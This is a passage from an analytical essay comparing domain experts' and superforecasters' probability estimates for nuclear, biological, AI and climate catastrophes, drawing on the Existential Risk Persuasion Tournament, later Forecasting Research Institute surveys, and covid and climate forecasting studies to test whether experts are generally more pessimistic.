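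Engineered pathogens resemble nuclear weapons in this respect, but AI differs from both. The biorisk experts' medians imply that one in three engineered pandemics that killed a tenth of humanity would cause extinction, compared with one in eighty for the superforecasters.

This counts against a single common cause. If the same pessimism had produced both the nuclear and the AI gaps, it should have affected the same step in both cases, because someone who tends to imagine the worst can do so as easily after an AI catastrophe as after a nuclear war.

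Superforecasters put the chance of extinction given an AI catastrophe at 18%, and experts put it at 25%. The superforecasters' figure left the experts less room to go higher, but the experts still stayed far below the limit of 100%. Measuring this step in odds, which have no upper limit, makes little difference, with an odds ratio of 1.5 for AI and 3.9 for nuclear weapons.

General pessimism is a more plausible explanation if it affects forecasts most where evidence is scarce, but this version fits the nuclear figures well and the AI figures less well. Decades without a nuclear war limit how much people can reasonably disagree about the chance of one, whereas nobody has any experience of what a full nuclear exchange would do to the climate. Nobody has experience of an AI catastrophe at all, which leaves room to disagree about the chance of one. But evidence about what would happen after an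 AI catastrophe is just as scarce, and the two groups nearly agree about that.

The non-domain experts' nuclear medians imply a 2.4% chance of extinction given a catastrophe, close to the superforecasters' 1.9%, while those of the general existential-risk experts imply 9.7%. So high estimates of the chance that a nuclear catastrophe would cause extinction seem confined to experts who study nuclear weapons or extinction. If experts in every field tend to give higher forecasts than superforecasters, that tendency shows up mainly in how likely they think a nuclear catastrophe is.

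The calculations above divide one median by another, which can give a different result from taking the median of each person's ratio. Suppose three experts put catastrophe at 4%, 8% and 20%, and extinction at 2%, 0.04% and 0.5%. Their estimates of extinction given catastrophe are then 50%, 0.5% and 2.5%, with a median of 2.5%. Dividing the median for extinction (0.5%) by the median for catastrophe (8%) gives 6.25%, which is two and a half times as large. Correcting an error of that size could remove most of the difference between nuclear experts and superforecasters on extinction given catastrophe. A proper calculation would need each person's forecasts for both events.

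The AI gap also depends a good deal on timing. After the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the world to a similar extent, would arrive by 2070. The table gives the median extinction estimates that Hadshar reports. Transformative AI here means AI that raises world output in some year more than 15% above that of any earlier year.

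| Assumption and date | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption, by 2100 | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| General intelligence by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |
| General intelligence by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| Transformative AI by 2070, extinction by 2100 | 1% | 3% | 3.0 |
| Transformative AI by 2070, extinction by 2200 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

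Most of the relative gap between AI experts' and superforecasters' forecasts disappears when both groups suppose that the technology arrives and then allow another century for things to go wrong. If the gap came from a general readiness to expect disaster, it should not shrink so much when people assume the technology exists. The pattern makes more sense if AI experts expected powerful AI, and the trouble it might cause, considerably earlier than superforecasters did.

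These results also call for caution because only 21 to 23 AI experts answered each question, and the survey defined extinction less carefully than the tournament had. Assuming general intelligence by 2070 narrows the gap as a ratio but widens it in percentage points, from about 1.8 points to five by 2100 and four by 2200. Nobody asked participants to assume a nuclear war and then estimate the chance of extinction, so we can't tell whether a similar assumption would have closed the nuclear gap.

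### Questions where general pessimism should also show

People who are pessimistic about everything should also give higher estimates for lesser dangers. The experts' median probability that a nuclear weapon will be used and kill more than 1,000 people by 2030 was 4.5%, compared with 4% for superforecasters. This is a log odds ratio of 0.12, about a sixth of the gap over nuclear catastrophe. If general pessimism had made the experts' odds twice the superforecasters', as it would have to do to account for the catastrophe gap, the experts' median here would have been close to 8%.

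This would be good evidence against a general disposition if more than four nuclear experts had answered. Their median forecast for the end of 2024 was 2% and the superforecasters' was 1.5%, another small difference.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the superforecasters expected more warheads in military stockpiles and more countries with nuclear weapons than the experts did, while the experts expected more use of the weapons. Someone with a general fear of nuclear catastrophe would presumably have expected both more weapons and more use of them. These disagreements were smaller than the one over extinction, and again few experts answered the questions.

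The biological questions show a similar mixture. The biorisk experts expected more attacks killing over 1,000 people by 2050 than the superforecasters did, but slightly fewer laboratory escapes on that scale (0.5 against 0.68). *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk* also reports forecasts of what share of an expert panel would agree that a given country had a biological weapons programme at some point between 2022 and 2050. The median forecasts for Russia were 95% among biorisk experts and 80% among superforecasters, and those for North Korea were 92.5% and 80%. For the United States, the experts' median was lower, at 8.5% against 30%. The experts did expect more countries to have programmes (10.5 against seven), but a general tendency to give higher forecasts should have raised their figure for the United States as well. Their answers seem instead to reflect firmer opinions about particular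 governments, whether or not those opinions were right.

Natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes are the cleanest control, because hardly anyone in the tournament specialised in them and they have little to do with AI or politics. Hadshar gives the superforecasters' median for a non-anthropogenic catastrophe by 2100 as 0.05%, but gives no expert median. Clancy's figure of 0.14%, for the third of respondents most worried about AI, can be used to guess at one. If the experts' median were also 0.14%, their odds would be 2.8 times the superforecasters', a gap 56% as large as the AI catastrophe gap in log odds. Many of the experts were less worried about AI than that third, so the real share is probably lower.

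Experts and superforecasters both put the chance of extinction by asteroids, volcanoes and similar causes at about 0.004%, which is a serious problem for any attempt to explain away the AI gap with the 96% figure. If a general tendency to give higher forecasts had multiplied the experts' odds of extinction by 7.5, as the nuclear gap would imply, they should have put that chance at about 0.03%.

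## Whether the gaps recur with other nuclear, biological and AI experts

The XPT's groups of experts were small, so different recruits could have changed their median forecasts considerably. The Forecasting Research Institute has since asked other experts about similar risks, many of them recruited through ordinary professional channels. If the gaps came from who was recruited, they should shrink or vanish in these later studies.

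### Nuclear specialists in 2024

Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024), in *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than ten million people within a five-year period by 2045. The experts' median was 5% and the superforecasters' was 1%. A separate sample of 401 members of the public gave 10%. The XPT's threshold for a catastrophe is about 80 times as many deaths.

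The researchers advertised through six professional bodies, including the European Leadership Network and the Project on Nuclear Issues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies. They also searched staff pages and the author lists of reports. To get a range of opinion, they asked the people they approached to nominate two others who would largely agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would largely disagree. Experts needed five years of relevant experience, or two years and a graduate degree. Most worked at universities or think tanks.

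This is a much better test of the sample explanation than anything in the XPT. The experts came from the mainstream of their field and didn't have to commit four months. The median expert spent about seven and a half hours on two surveys, and the researchers paid for the time. Yet the nuclear gap was wider, with the experts' median five times the superforecasters', compared with twice in the XPT.

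Worried specialists may still have been more likely to reply. About a quarter of the experts gave 1% or less, so it would take roughly 55 more experts, all below 1%, to bring their median down to the superforecasters'. Another 61 people registered and had enough experience but did not finish the first survey, and nearly all of them would have had to answer below 1% to close the gap. At least 275 specialists received an email but never registered, and there could be more sceptics among them.

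Answers varied widely within each group. The middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 18.5%, and the middle half of the superforecasters' from 0.15% to 2.3%. These ranges imply standard deviations of about 2.3 and 2.0 in log odds. The earlier formula for the standard error of a median then gives a 95% interval of about 2 to 13 for the odds ratio, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap.

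That spread also makes the XPT's nuclear figures look less reliable. The interval calculated earlier for the XPT's nuclear gap is based on an assumed standard deviation of 1.1 among the thirteen experts. If their forecasts varied as much as those of the 2024 experts, the true gap could have been anything from zero to more than the AI gap.

In log odds, the 2024 gap is 1.65, or 90% of the XPT's gap over AI catastrophe. The XPT's nuclear gap was only 40% of it. If the 2024 figure is the better guide to how far specialists and superforecasters differ in general, there is hardly any AI remainder. The comparison is rough, because the 2024 event is smaller and the deadline is 55 years earlier. With sampling error alone, this share could be anywhere from 38% to 141%. But the result is still good evidence for the general-pessimism explanation, and it suggests the remainder calculated from the XPT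 isn't very reliable.

Part of the difference between the two studies comes from the superforecasters. The 2024 superforecasters' 1% by 2045 is about 0.05% a year if spread evenly. The XPT's superforecasters gave almost the same annual rate, 0.05% to 0.06%, for a nuclear war that killed eighty times as many people. The experts' annual rate was higher in 2024 than in the XPT, about 0.25% compared with 0.12%, as one would expect for a smaller disaster. Either the superforecasters of 2024 were less worried about nuclear war than those of 2022, or the lower threshold made little difference to them. The gap between experts and superforecasters partly depends on which superforecasters take part.

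A 2015 poll suggests that the XPT's nuclear experts were not unusually alarmed for experts in their field. The Project for Study of the 21st Century asked 50 national security experts how likely a nuclear conflict deadlier than the Second World War was in the next 25 years. Williams and colleagues give their median answer as 5% in the text and 6.8% in a table. The XPT's experts put the chance of a war about ten times as deadly by 2050 at 3.4%.

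### Where the nuclear groups disagree

Williams and colleagues found no significant relation between an expert's estimate and either age or years in the field. If learning about false alarms made specialists more fearful, those with more experience should have given higher estimates. The result fits the idea that people who already worry about nuclear war choose to study it, although a sample of 110 could miss a modest trend. Government-affiliated experts tended to give lower estimates and those at advocacy organisations higher ones, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

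The experts also chose the region they knew best, which allows a small test of whether specialists exaggerate the risks they study. Those who chose the Korean peninsula gave it a 28% chance of being the main cause if a nuclear disaster happened, while the other experts gave it 20%. Specialists on Russia and NATO, and on China and the United States, also rated their own region slightly higher, but chance could explain the difference. Specialists on India and Pakistan gave the same figure as everyone else. An effect this small would not explain the gap between 1% and 5%.

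Similar proportions of experts and superforecasters said that deterrence was fragile, that a nuclear strike would lead to retaliation, or that the world should aim for complete disarmament. In Tetlock's 1997 survey, people who thought deterrence was fragile gave much higher probabilities of nuclear war, but in 2024 that belief was not significantly related to either group's estimates. The two groups' probabilities still differed by a factor of five, so some of the gap may come from how they turn opinions into numbers.

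The differences between the groups are clearer in forecasts of particular events. The table gives median probabilities from the same study. An accidental detonation is one that no leader ordered, and an inadvertent one follows a mistaken belief that an attack is under way. A military conflict counts only if it kills more than 500 people in a year. The last two rows cover proposed safeguards: a secure communications link between the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, and reviews in which each state looks for ways its own weapons could be launched by mistake.

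| Event | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidental detonation by 2030 | 1% | 0.05% | 20 |
| Inadvertent detonation by 2030 | 1.3% | 0.1% | 13 |
| Deliberate detonation by 2030 | 1% | 0.5% | 2.0 |
| Conflict between India and Pakistan by 2030 | 20% | 6.5% | 3.1 |
| Conflict between Russia and the US by 2030 | 5% | 1.8% | 2.8 |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 | 25% | 19% | 1.3 |
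| Iran acquires nuclear weapons by 2030 | 25% | 30% | 0.8 |
| Another new state acquires them by 2030 | 1% | 5% | 0.2 |
| Communications link within three years | 15% | 10% | 1.5 |
| Safety reviews within three years | 15% | 7% | 2.1 |

The ratios range from 0.2 to 20, which a uniform tendency to expect the worst would not produce. The experts thought the spread of nuclear weapons less likely than the superforecasters did, as the proliferation specialists had in Tetlock's study. They also thought both safeguards more likely to be adopted, and expected them to reduce the risk more. Some of their apparent pessimism may therefore be a tendency to give higher probabilities to unusual events, including welcome ones.

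Experts and superforecasters differ most over accidents and false alarms, which nuclear specialists know in detail and can easily picture. These gaps hardly affect the experts' overall 5% estimate of a disaster. An accidental detonation would not change the median expert's estimate, while an inadvertent one would triple it to 15%. With a 1.3% chance of an inadvertent detonation, this route contributes about 0.2 percentage points to the 5%.

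War between the great powers matters more. If Russia and the United States started fighting, both groups would roughly triple their estimates, the experts to about 15% and the superforecasters to about 3%. The experts' estimate would still be five times higher, so the disagreement is mostly about how a war would develop rather than whether one will start. Nuclear experts in the XPT also disagreed with superforecasters more about how far a nuclear war would go than about whether one would happen.

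The study also weakens one of Clancy's reasons for siding with the superforecasters. In the XPT, people who were good at predicting other participants' answers gave lower estimates of catastrophe. Williams and colleagues asked everyone to predict the median expert's forecasts. In this study, the relationship depended on which forecasts people had to predict. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the headline figure gave a median estimate of 25%, compared with 2% for the best third and 0.5% for the middle third. But experts who were better at predicting other experts' forecasts for events by 2030 generally gave higher estimates of a nuclear disaster.

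### Biologists and biosecurity experts in 2025

For biological risk, the best test would be to ask the same experts and superforecasters for two estimates, one assuming no further advances in AI and one assuming such advances. If experts are generally more pessimistic, their estimates should be higher than superforecasters' even without the advances. If the two groups disagree only about AI, their estimates should be similar without the advances and differ with them.

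The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a 2025 study with roughly this design, in which 46 experts and 22 superforecasters estimated how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, members of a professional consortium for engineering biology, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks. More than three quarters had doctorates, and 59% had experience of both biosecurity and laboratory work.

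The 0.3% and 1.5% mentioned earlier are the experts' median forecasts. The higher one is their forecast if a language model matched the best of several teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. The institute describes the superforecasters' results as "similar", but its summary gives no figures for them.

Taken at face value, this does not fit either prediction. The superforecasters seem to have reacted to the hypothetical AI much as the experts did, which counts against the idea that they dismiss dangers from AI. The study also shows no sign of the XPT's huge gap over pathogens. Its experts included many working biologists, whereas the XPT had partly sought people interested in existential risk, so the result somewhat supports the sample explanation.

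Lower severity may explain the agreement just as well. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far less severe than extinction, and in the XPT the groups also gave fairly similar estimates for laboratory escapes and biological attacks. A twofold gap could also have gone unnoticed. If the answers were as scattered as those about nuclear war, the margin of error with samples of 46 and 22 would be about a factor of 3.5 in either direction.

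Both groups also expected such a model to arrive later than it did. OpenAI's o3 had already matched the virologists by April 2025. The experts' knowledge of biology did not help them predict this, and the superforecasters were no more sceptical than the experts.

Active Site, a research group, later ran a trial to test how access to language models affected people's laboratory skills. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than experts in biosecurity or virology did. Most forecasters then slightly lowered their estimates of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their estimates also moved much closer together once they had seen the results and each other's forecasts.

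The XPT's participants argued for four months without converging in this way. The trial measured something directly relevant to the forecast, while the XPT's participants had no comparable measurement for extinction. This suggests that the two groups can agree when they have relevant evidence. It also fits the version of general pessimism in which temperament matters most where evidence is scarce.

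### AI experts in 2025 and 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts chosen from industry, universities and policy organisations. The respondents in *Wave 2* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025) were 277 experts (63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at think tanks), 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. "AI expert" therefore includes people here who neither build AI systems nor study their safety.

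This breadth seems not to matter much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences in belief among the computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. It also reports few differences between the experts and the superforecasters, but where they differed, the experts tended to expect more AI progress.

In May and June 2026, the panel answered a question about AI catastrophe very close to the XPT's, with the same death threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the experts' medians as 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. Their medians for a catastrophe from any cause were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

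These experts were much less worried about the long run than the XPT's AI experts, who had given a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The institute's accounts of the 2026 survey do not include superforecasters' medians for this question, so the current gap can't be calculated from them. As a rough comparison, the new experts' estimate is 2.3 times the 2.13% given by the XPT's superforecasters, while the XPT experts' estimate was 5.6 times that figure. On this comparison, using the new experts' estimate removes more than half of the AI gap, measured in log odds.

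The two surveys were four years apart, so opinions may have changed between them. AI has advanced quickly since 2022, which would probably have raised people's estimates, but governments have also begun to respond, which may have lowered them.

The panel's forecasts under different assumptions help to separate the effect of who was recruited from the effect of how much progress they expect. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 as 2% if progress to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow case AI remains a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Two people with the same temperament could differ fivefold, a gap almost as wide as the XPT's over AI, because one expects slow progress and the other rapid.

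But expectations about progress can't explain everything. The XPT's AI experts gave 12% without assuming any particular rate of progress, while the panel gives 10% even if AI overtakes the best humans by 2030. The XPT's experts therefore seem to have been more worried about the consequences of powerful AI, not just more confident that it was coming. This favours the sample explanation for at least part of the AI gap.

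In the same survey, the AI experts of 2026 do not look more worried about other catastrophes than the XPT's superforecasters did in 2022, though the comparison relies on subtracting medians, which is crude. If progress is rapid, the experts' medians are 10% for AI and 15% for any cause, which leaves about 5% for everything else. Their medians without any assumption about progress also leave about 5%. The XPT's superforecasters gave 9% for all causes and 2.13% for AI, which leaves about 7%. If the experts turn out to be more worried about AI than the superforecasters on their own panel, that would be hard to explain by general pessimism.

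### Whether the AI gap has reversed

On some questions about AI, the superforecasters now give the higher estimate. In the ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, the median expert 62% and the public 35%. The experts and superforecasters both thought that such an event, if it happens, is as likely to come before 2035 as after.

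Superforecasters also no longer expect slower AI progress than experts do. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The institute defined this as a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100. If it happens, the experts' median year is 2050 and the superforecasters' is 2047.

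The superforecasters also expected faster progress on software tasks than the experts did. Their median forecast for when an AI would achieve an 80% success rate on tasks that take a human expert eight hours was 2028, while the experts' median was 2030.

This is a recent change. In 2025 the panel rated how important AI would be by 2040, on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among people who answered then and again nine months later, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The difference between the groups roughly halved because the superforecasters' average rose about twice as much.

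If superforecasters simply had a fixed tendency to expect little change, they should not have revised their views of AI faster than the experts did. The suspicion of hype that some participants described in 2022 seems a better explanation, because it is a belief about AI that the progress of the past few years would weaken.

However, experts could change their minds about timing and still be inclined to expect disaster. They no longer expect powerful AI sooner than the superforecasters do, but they remain gloomier about its effects. Among the experts, 57.5% expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 69.8% of the superforecasters. The new forecasts help distinguish the two explanations. If the XPT gap came mainly from different expectations about when powerful AI would arrive, the gap over AI catastrophe should now be small. If it came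 from general pessimism, the gap should still be about as wide as the nuclear one.

The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in July 2026 an AI model matched superforecasters' accuracy on its benchmark of forecasting questions. The institute then asked four leading models about catastrophic risk. Their median estimates were 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 19% for one from any cause, almost the same as the XPT experts' 12% and 20%. The models may have learned from published forecasts, including the XPT's, so this is not independent support for the experts. But it does suggest that a forecaster can be accurate on short-range questions without giving low estimates of catastrophe.

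### The later studies compared

The table gives the main results from the later studies, with the number of respondents in brackets where the institute reports it for the question. The events range from 50 deaths to more than 800 million, and the periods from one year to most of a century. In the XPT, the gaps tended to be wider for more extreme outcomes, so the close agreement on smaller harms is weak evidence that the groups agree about catastrophes. Of the three studies, only the nuclear one has published medians from both groups for deaths in the millions.

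| Study and event | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 nuclear study: more than 10 million deaths by 2045 | 5% (110) | 1% (41) | 5.0 |
| 2025 biorisk study: human-caused epidemic in 2028 | 0.3% (46) | "similar" (22) | Not given |
| 2025 biorisk study: the same, if AI matches top virologists | 1.5% (46) | "similar" (22) | Not given |
| LEAP, 2026: AI catastrophe by 2030 | 0.3% | Not given | Not given |
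| LEAP, 2026: AI catastrophe by 2050 | 2% | Not given | Not given |
| LEAP, 2026: AI catastrophe by 2100 | 5% | Not given | Not given |
| LEAP, 2026: AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 0.9 |
| LEAP, 2026: panel agrees that general AI exists before 2100 | 80% | 80% | 1.0 |

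## Climate change and other fields where specialists and outsiders have been compared

If specialists are more pessimistic than superforecasters whatever they study, the gap should also appear in fields with no special connection to human extinction. Climate change offers the best evidence, because both groups made forecasts about it in the XPT and researchers have surveyed climate scientists and economists several times since the 1990s. Studies of covid and of how people rate everyday hazards add some evidence about specialists and the general public.

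### Climate forecasts in the tournament

The XPT's climate questions covered global surface temperature, the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, the amount of carbon dioxide that machines capture directly from the air, and the share of electricity from solar and wind power. The two groups almost agreed on temperature. Superforecasters expected the world in 2100 to be 2.6°C warmer than in 1850–1900, and climate experts expected 2.55°C.

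Fourteen of the roughly 20 experts on biorisk and climate worked on biorisk, so the climate medians probably come from about six people. With so few people, a difference of 0.05 degrees is not meaningful.

The Forecasting Research Institute scored the resolved questions and found that the experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters about hydrogen and carbon capture, and less accurate. Experts who expected the worst in their own field would presumably have doubted that cheap clean technology was coming.

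The XPT's climate experts also seem fairly typical of their profession. *Climate experts surveyed for views on future warming* (Lejtenyi, 2024) describes a survey of 211 people who wrote reports for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. Their median forecast was 2.7°C by 2100, according to Solar Daily, and 86% expected more than 2°C. EcoWatch reports a separate Guardian poll of IPCC scientists, in which nearly 80% expected at least 2.5°C and almost half expected at least 3°C, so the median must have been just under 3°C. The XPT climate experts' forecast was slightly lower than their colleagues', whereas it should have been higher if recruitment through existential-risk networks had brought in unusually alarmed experts.

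*The Extinction Tournament*, the Astral Codex Ten post about the XPT, attributes the agreement on warming to past data. It argues that both groups used such data where it existed and disagreed only about things that had never happened, such as a global nuclear war. Warming fits this explanation well, since scientists have spent decades modelling it. Natural pathogens fit less well, because there are centuries of data on plagues and the experts' estimate of the chance of a very deadly one was still about twice the superforecasters'. The post regards both estimates as reasonable readings of the historical record. That may be right, but it means people can disagree even when they have a long record to use.

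### Why a warming forecast is not a catastrophe estimate

Two people who agree about the most likely amount of warming can give very different probabilities of extreme warming. Suppose both have a median forecast of 2.6°C and treat the possible outcomes as normally distributed. If one uses a standard deviation of 0.6°C and the other 1°C, the first puts the chance of more than 5°C at 0.003% and the second at 0.8%, about 250 times as high.

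They could also disagree about what 5°C of warming would do to harvests and governments. The XPT's definition of a catastrophe fits climate change poorly because it requires the deaths to occur within five years. Someone could expect warming to kill hundreds of millions of people over a century and still give a low probability of a catastrophe by that definition.

So the agreement on warming doesn't rule out a large gap over climate catastrophe. On biorisk, the XPT's two groups agreed about health emergencies by 2030 but were very far apart on extinction.

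### Superforecasters on extinction by climate change

The superforecasters' half of the missing comparison exists. For Good Judgment's *Superforecasting Long-Term Risks and Climate Change* (2022), which appeared while the XPT was running, 51 superforecasters answered 22 questions about emissions, food, deaths from extreme weather and related subjects. Two questions were whether climate change would be a cause of human extinction by 2100 and by 2300. Climate change would count as a cause if extinction would not have happened without it, even if something else, such as a war, caused most of the deaths.

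The combined forecasts were 1% by 2100 and 3% by 2300. A few people account for most of each figure, which is why both look high compared with the XPT's medians. Of the 26 superforecasters active on the question for 2300, 21 answered 1% or less, four answered between 2% and 5%, and one answered 55%. If the combined forecast is close to a simple average, that one person contributed about two of the three percentage points. For 2100, all but one answered between 0% and 1%, and the median of those answers was 0.00055%. The XPT superforecasters' medians were about 700 times as high for extinction by AI and about 135 times as high for nuclear extinction.

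It is difficult to reconcile such a low figure with what some of the participants wrote. One of them calculated the risk as

*P* = Σ *p*ⱼ*c*ⱼ,

where *p*ⱼ is the chance that danger *j* causes extinction by 2100 and *c*ⱼ is the share of those cases in which climate change is a necessary condition. For example, this person put extinction by nuclear war at 0.1% and thought climate change would be necessary in a tenth of such cases, which adds 0.01%. Adding engineered pandemics, AI, nanotechnology, natural disasters and unknown dangers brought the total to 0.048%, almost 90 times the median.

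Another participant assumed that climate change would be a necessary condition in 5% to 30% of extinction scenarios. The XPT's superforecasters put extinction from all causes at 1%, so on that assumption the climate figure should be between 0.05% and 0.3%. A figure of 0.00055% would require a total extinction risk of about 0.01% or less. The two projects defined extinction differently and may have shared only some of their participants, but a discrepancy this large is another reason to be wary of tiny probabilities, including those given by superforecasters.

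The calculation also shows why a gap between experts and superforecasters on climate, if someone measured it, would be an imperfect test of general pessimism. Many superforecasters thought the main danger of climate change was that it could lead to conflict, including nuclear war and attacks with engineered pathogens. An expert who gives high estimates for those risks would also give a higher estimate for extinction from climate change, even if they agreed with the superforecasters about the climate itself.

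Ten climate and environmental specialists commented on the first round of forecasts and sent further sources, which the superforecasters could use to revise their answers. The specialists only advised, so there is no specialist median to compare with the superforecasters'.

Many of the superforecasters expected political division to hold back cuts in emissions, and just under a third thought that climate policy would help to bring emissions down by 2050. Good Judgment reports that they considered the collapse of societies a much more serious possibility than extinction. Their main reason for the low extinction figure was that people live in so many climates that some would survive almost anything. The XPT's participants made a similar argument about nuclear war. The low figure seems to reflect a specific belief about how hard it is to kill everyone, rather than a general tendency to expect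 good outcomes.

### Economists and natural scientists

Outside forecasting tournaments, the best-known disagreement over climate damage is between two groups of specialists, natural scientists and economists. For *Expert opinion on climate change*, Nordhaus (1994) interviewed 19 social and natural scientists in depth about the economic impact of several warming scenarios. Their estimates varied enormously, and the natural scientists expected far more damage than the mainstream economists did.

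Whether Nordhaus's results are an example of specialist pessimism depends on who counts as a specialist. They are if natural scientists are the specialists and economists the outsiders. But Nordhaus asked about economic losses, on which economists have a good claim to be the specialists, and the economists were less alarmed.

Climate scientists and economists know about different parts of the problem. The Clark Center's *Is the World Going to Meet its Climate Targets?*, which introduces a poll of European economists, argues that scientists are well placed to comment on how the climate changes, but that the world's response depends on incentives, trade-offs and the adoption of technology, which economists study. A physicist may underestimate how well farmers adapt to new conditions, and an economist may underestimate how abruptly those conditions could change.

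Economists and their critics disagree about climate tipping points, thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly or irreversibly. *Economists’ erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) cites a scientific review that concluded several parts of the system could reach a tipping point this century, with Arctic sea ice and the Greenland ice sheet most at risk. The economic estimates the paper examines typically assume that none will before 2100. Economists had read the science, and Nordhaus cited the same review to justify leaving tipping points out of his damage estimates. The paper is an attack on these economists, so it is not a neutral account. Still, the two sides drew opposite conclusions from the same review, probably because they model the problem differently, and temperament would explain little of the disagreement.

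They may also count different losses. *Climate Change Policy*, an analysis of uncertainty about climate damage, criticized researchers for paying little attention to impacts without a market price. The extinction of a species hardly affects national income, but a biologist may consider it a very large loss. Such differences in values could explain part of the gap that Nordhaus found, but they would not affect an estimate of how many people will die.

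These disagreements matter for policy because some economists want to use expert opinion directly. According to Howard and Sylvan (2016), the economist Robert Pindyck proposed abandoning the standard models of climate costs and instead averaging experts' estimates of the cost of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Howard and Sylvan preferred to keep the models and use surveys to set their most uncertain values. With either method, the result could depend heavily on how many natural scientists the survey organisers invite.

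Economists who study the climate have also become more worried. The Institute for Policy Integrity (2021) invited 2,169 economists who had published on climate change in leading economics journals to take a 15-question survey, and 738 did. PreventionWeb's *Gauging economic consensus on climate change* describes them as more alarmed than respondents five years earlier, and reports that they expected climate change to slow economic growth and increase inequality. The most concerned economists may have been the most likely to reply.

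The same economists were optimistic that many zero-emission technologies would be practical and affordable. They also widely agreed that reaching net-zero emissions by mid-century would probably be worth the cost. They worried about damage but had confidence in solutions, so it is hard to call them generally pessimistic. The nuclear experts of 2024 similarly combined worry with more faith in safeguards than the superforecasters had.

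Nordhaus compared specialists with one another, as did Pindyck in a later survey of economists and climate scientists about extreme outcomes, so neither measured a gap between specialists and superforecasters. The disagreements among specialists do show that "the experts" can be a misleading category, because a tournament that recruited only one of these professions would have reported a very different expert median.

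### Forecasts of covid and Ebola

The covid pandemic allowed researchers to check specialists' forecasts of a real disaster within months. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts and 2,086 British laypeople how bad the pandemic would be by the end of the year (*How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*). The researchers recruited the experts through social media. Most were statisticians, mathematical modellers or clinicians, while 19 were epidemiologists and one was a virologist.

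The table gives median forecasts. The highly numerate group is the quarter of the public who did best on a numeracy test. The first outcome is an official count, and the researchers derived the other three from later estimates of how deadly the virus was.

| Forecast for the end of 2020 | Experts | Highly numerate public | All public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
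| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.55 |

The experts were more accurate than the public on every question, but their forecast of British deaths was only 40% of the real figure. They expected 16 times as many infections as the public did but thought each infection less than a quarter as deadly, so they were not generally more or less pessimistic. A general tendency to fear the worst would have raised both estimates. The public may have relied on official case counts, which missed most infections when tests were scarce and so made the virus look rarer and deadlier than it was.

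A single total can hide where people disagree, as with the estimates of extinction by AI and nuclear weapons. The experts forecast only one and a half times as many deaths as the public did, which doesn't show how differently the two groups understood the disease.

Each person also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the right answer. Well-calibrated ranges would contain the answer to about three of the four questions, but the experts' ranges contained an average of 1.8. For British deaths, 36% of the experts' ranges contained the outcome, compared with 10% of the public's. The median expert had guessed far too low, so most of the experts' ranges that missed were presumably too low as well.

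Specialists on infectious disease have also overestimated outbreaks. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of published expert and model forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak. Only 37% came within 50% of the actual number of deaths, and four of the seven best-case forecasts predicted more deaths than occurred. The warnings may have helped prompt the response that reduced deaths, in which case the forecasters were less alarmist than they look. Together, the covid and Ebola forecasts give little support to the idea that specialists always err towards predicting disaster.

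Participants in the covid survey predicted how large an outbreak would become after it had begun, whereas those in the XPT predicted whether something far worse would ever start. The covid survey also compared experts with the public, who would be a poor substitute for superforecasters.

### Experts' and the public's ratings of hazards

Psychologists who study risk perception have often found experts calmer than other people. Paul Slovic's *Perception of Risk* (1987) is the classic statement of this view, and the standard example is nuclear power, which alarms the public much more than it alarms experts. Gene Rowe and George Wright argued in a 2001 critique that the evidence for a general difference between expert and lay judgements was weaker than people supposed.

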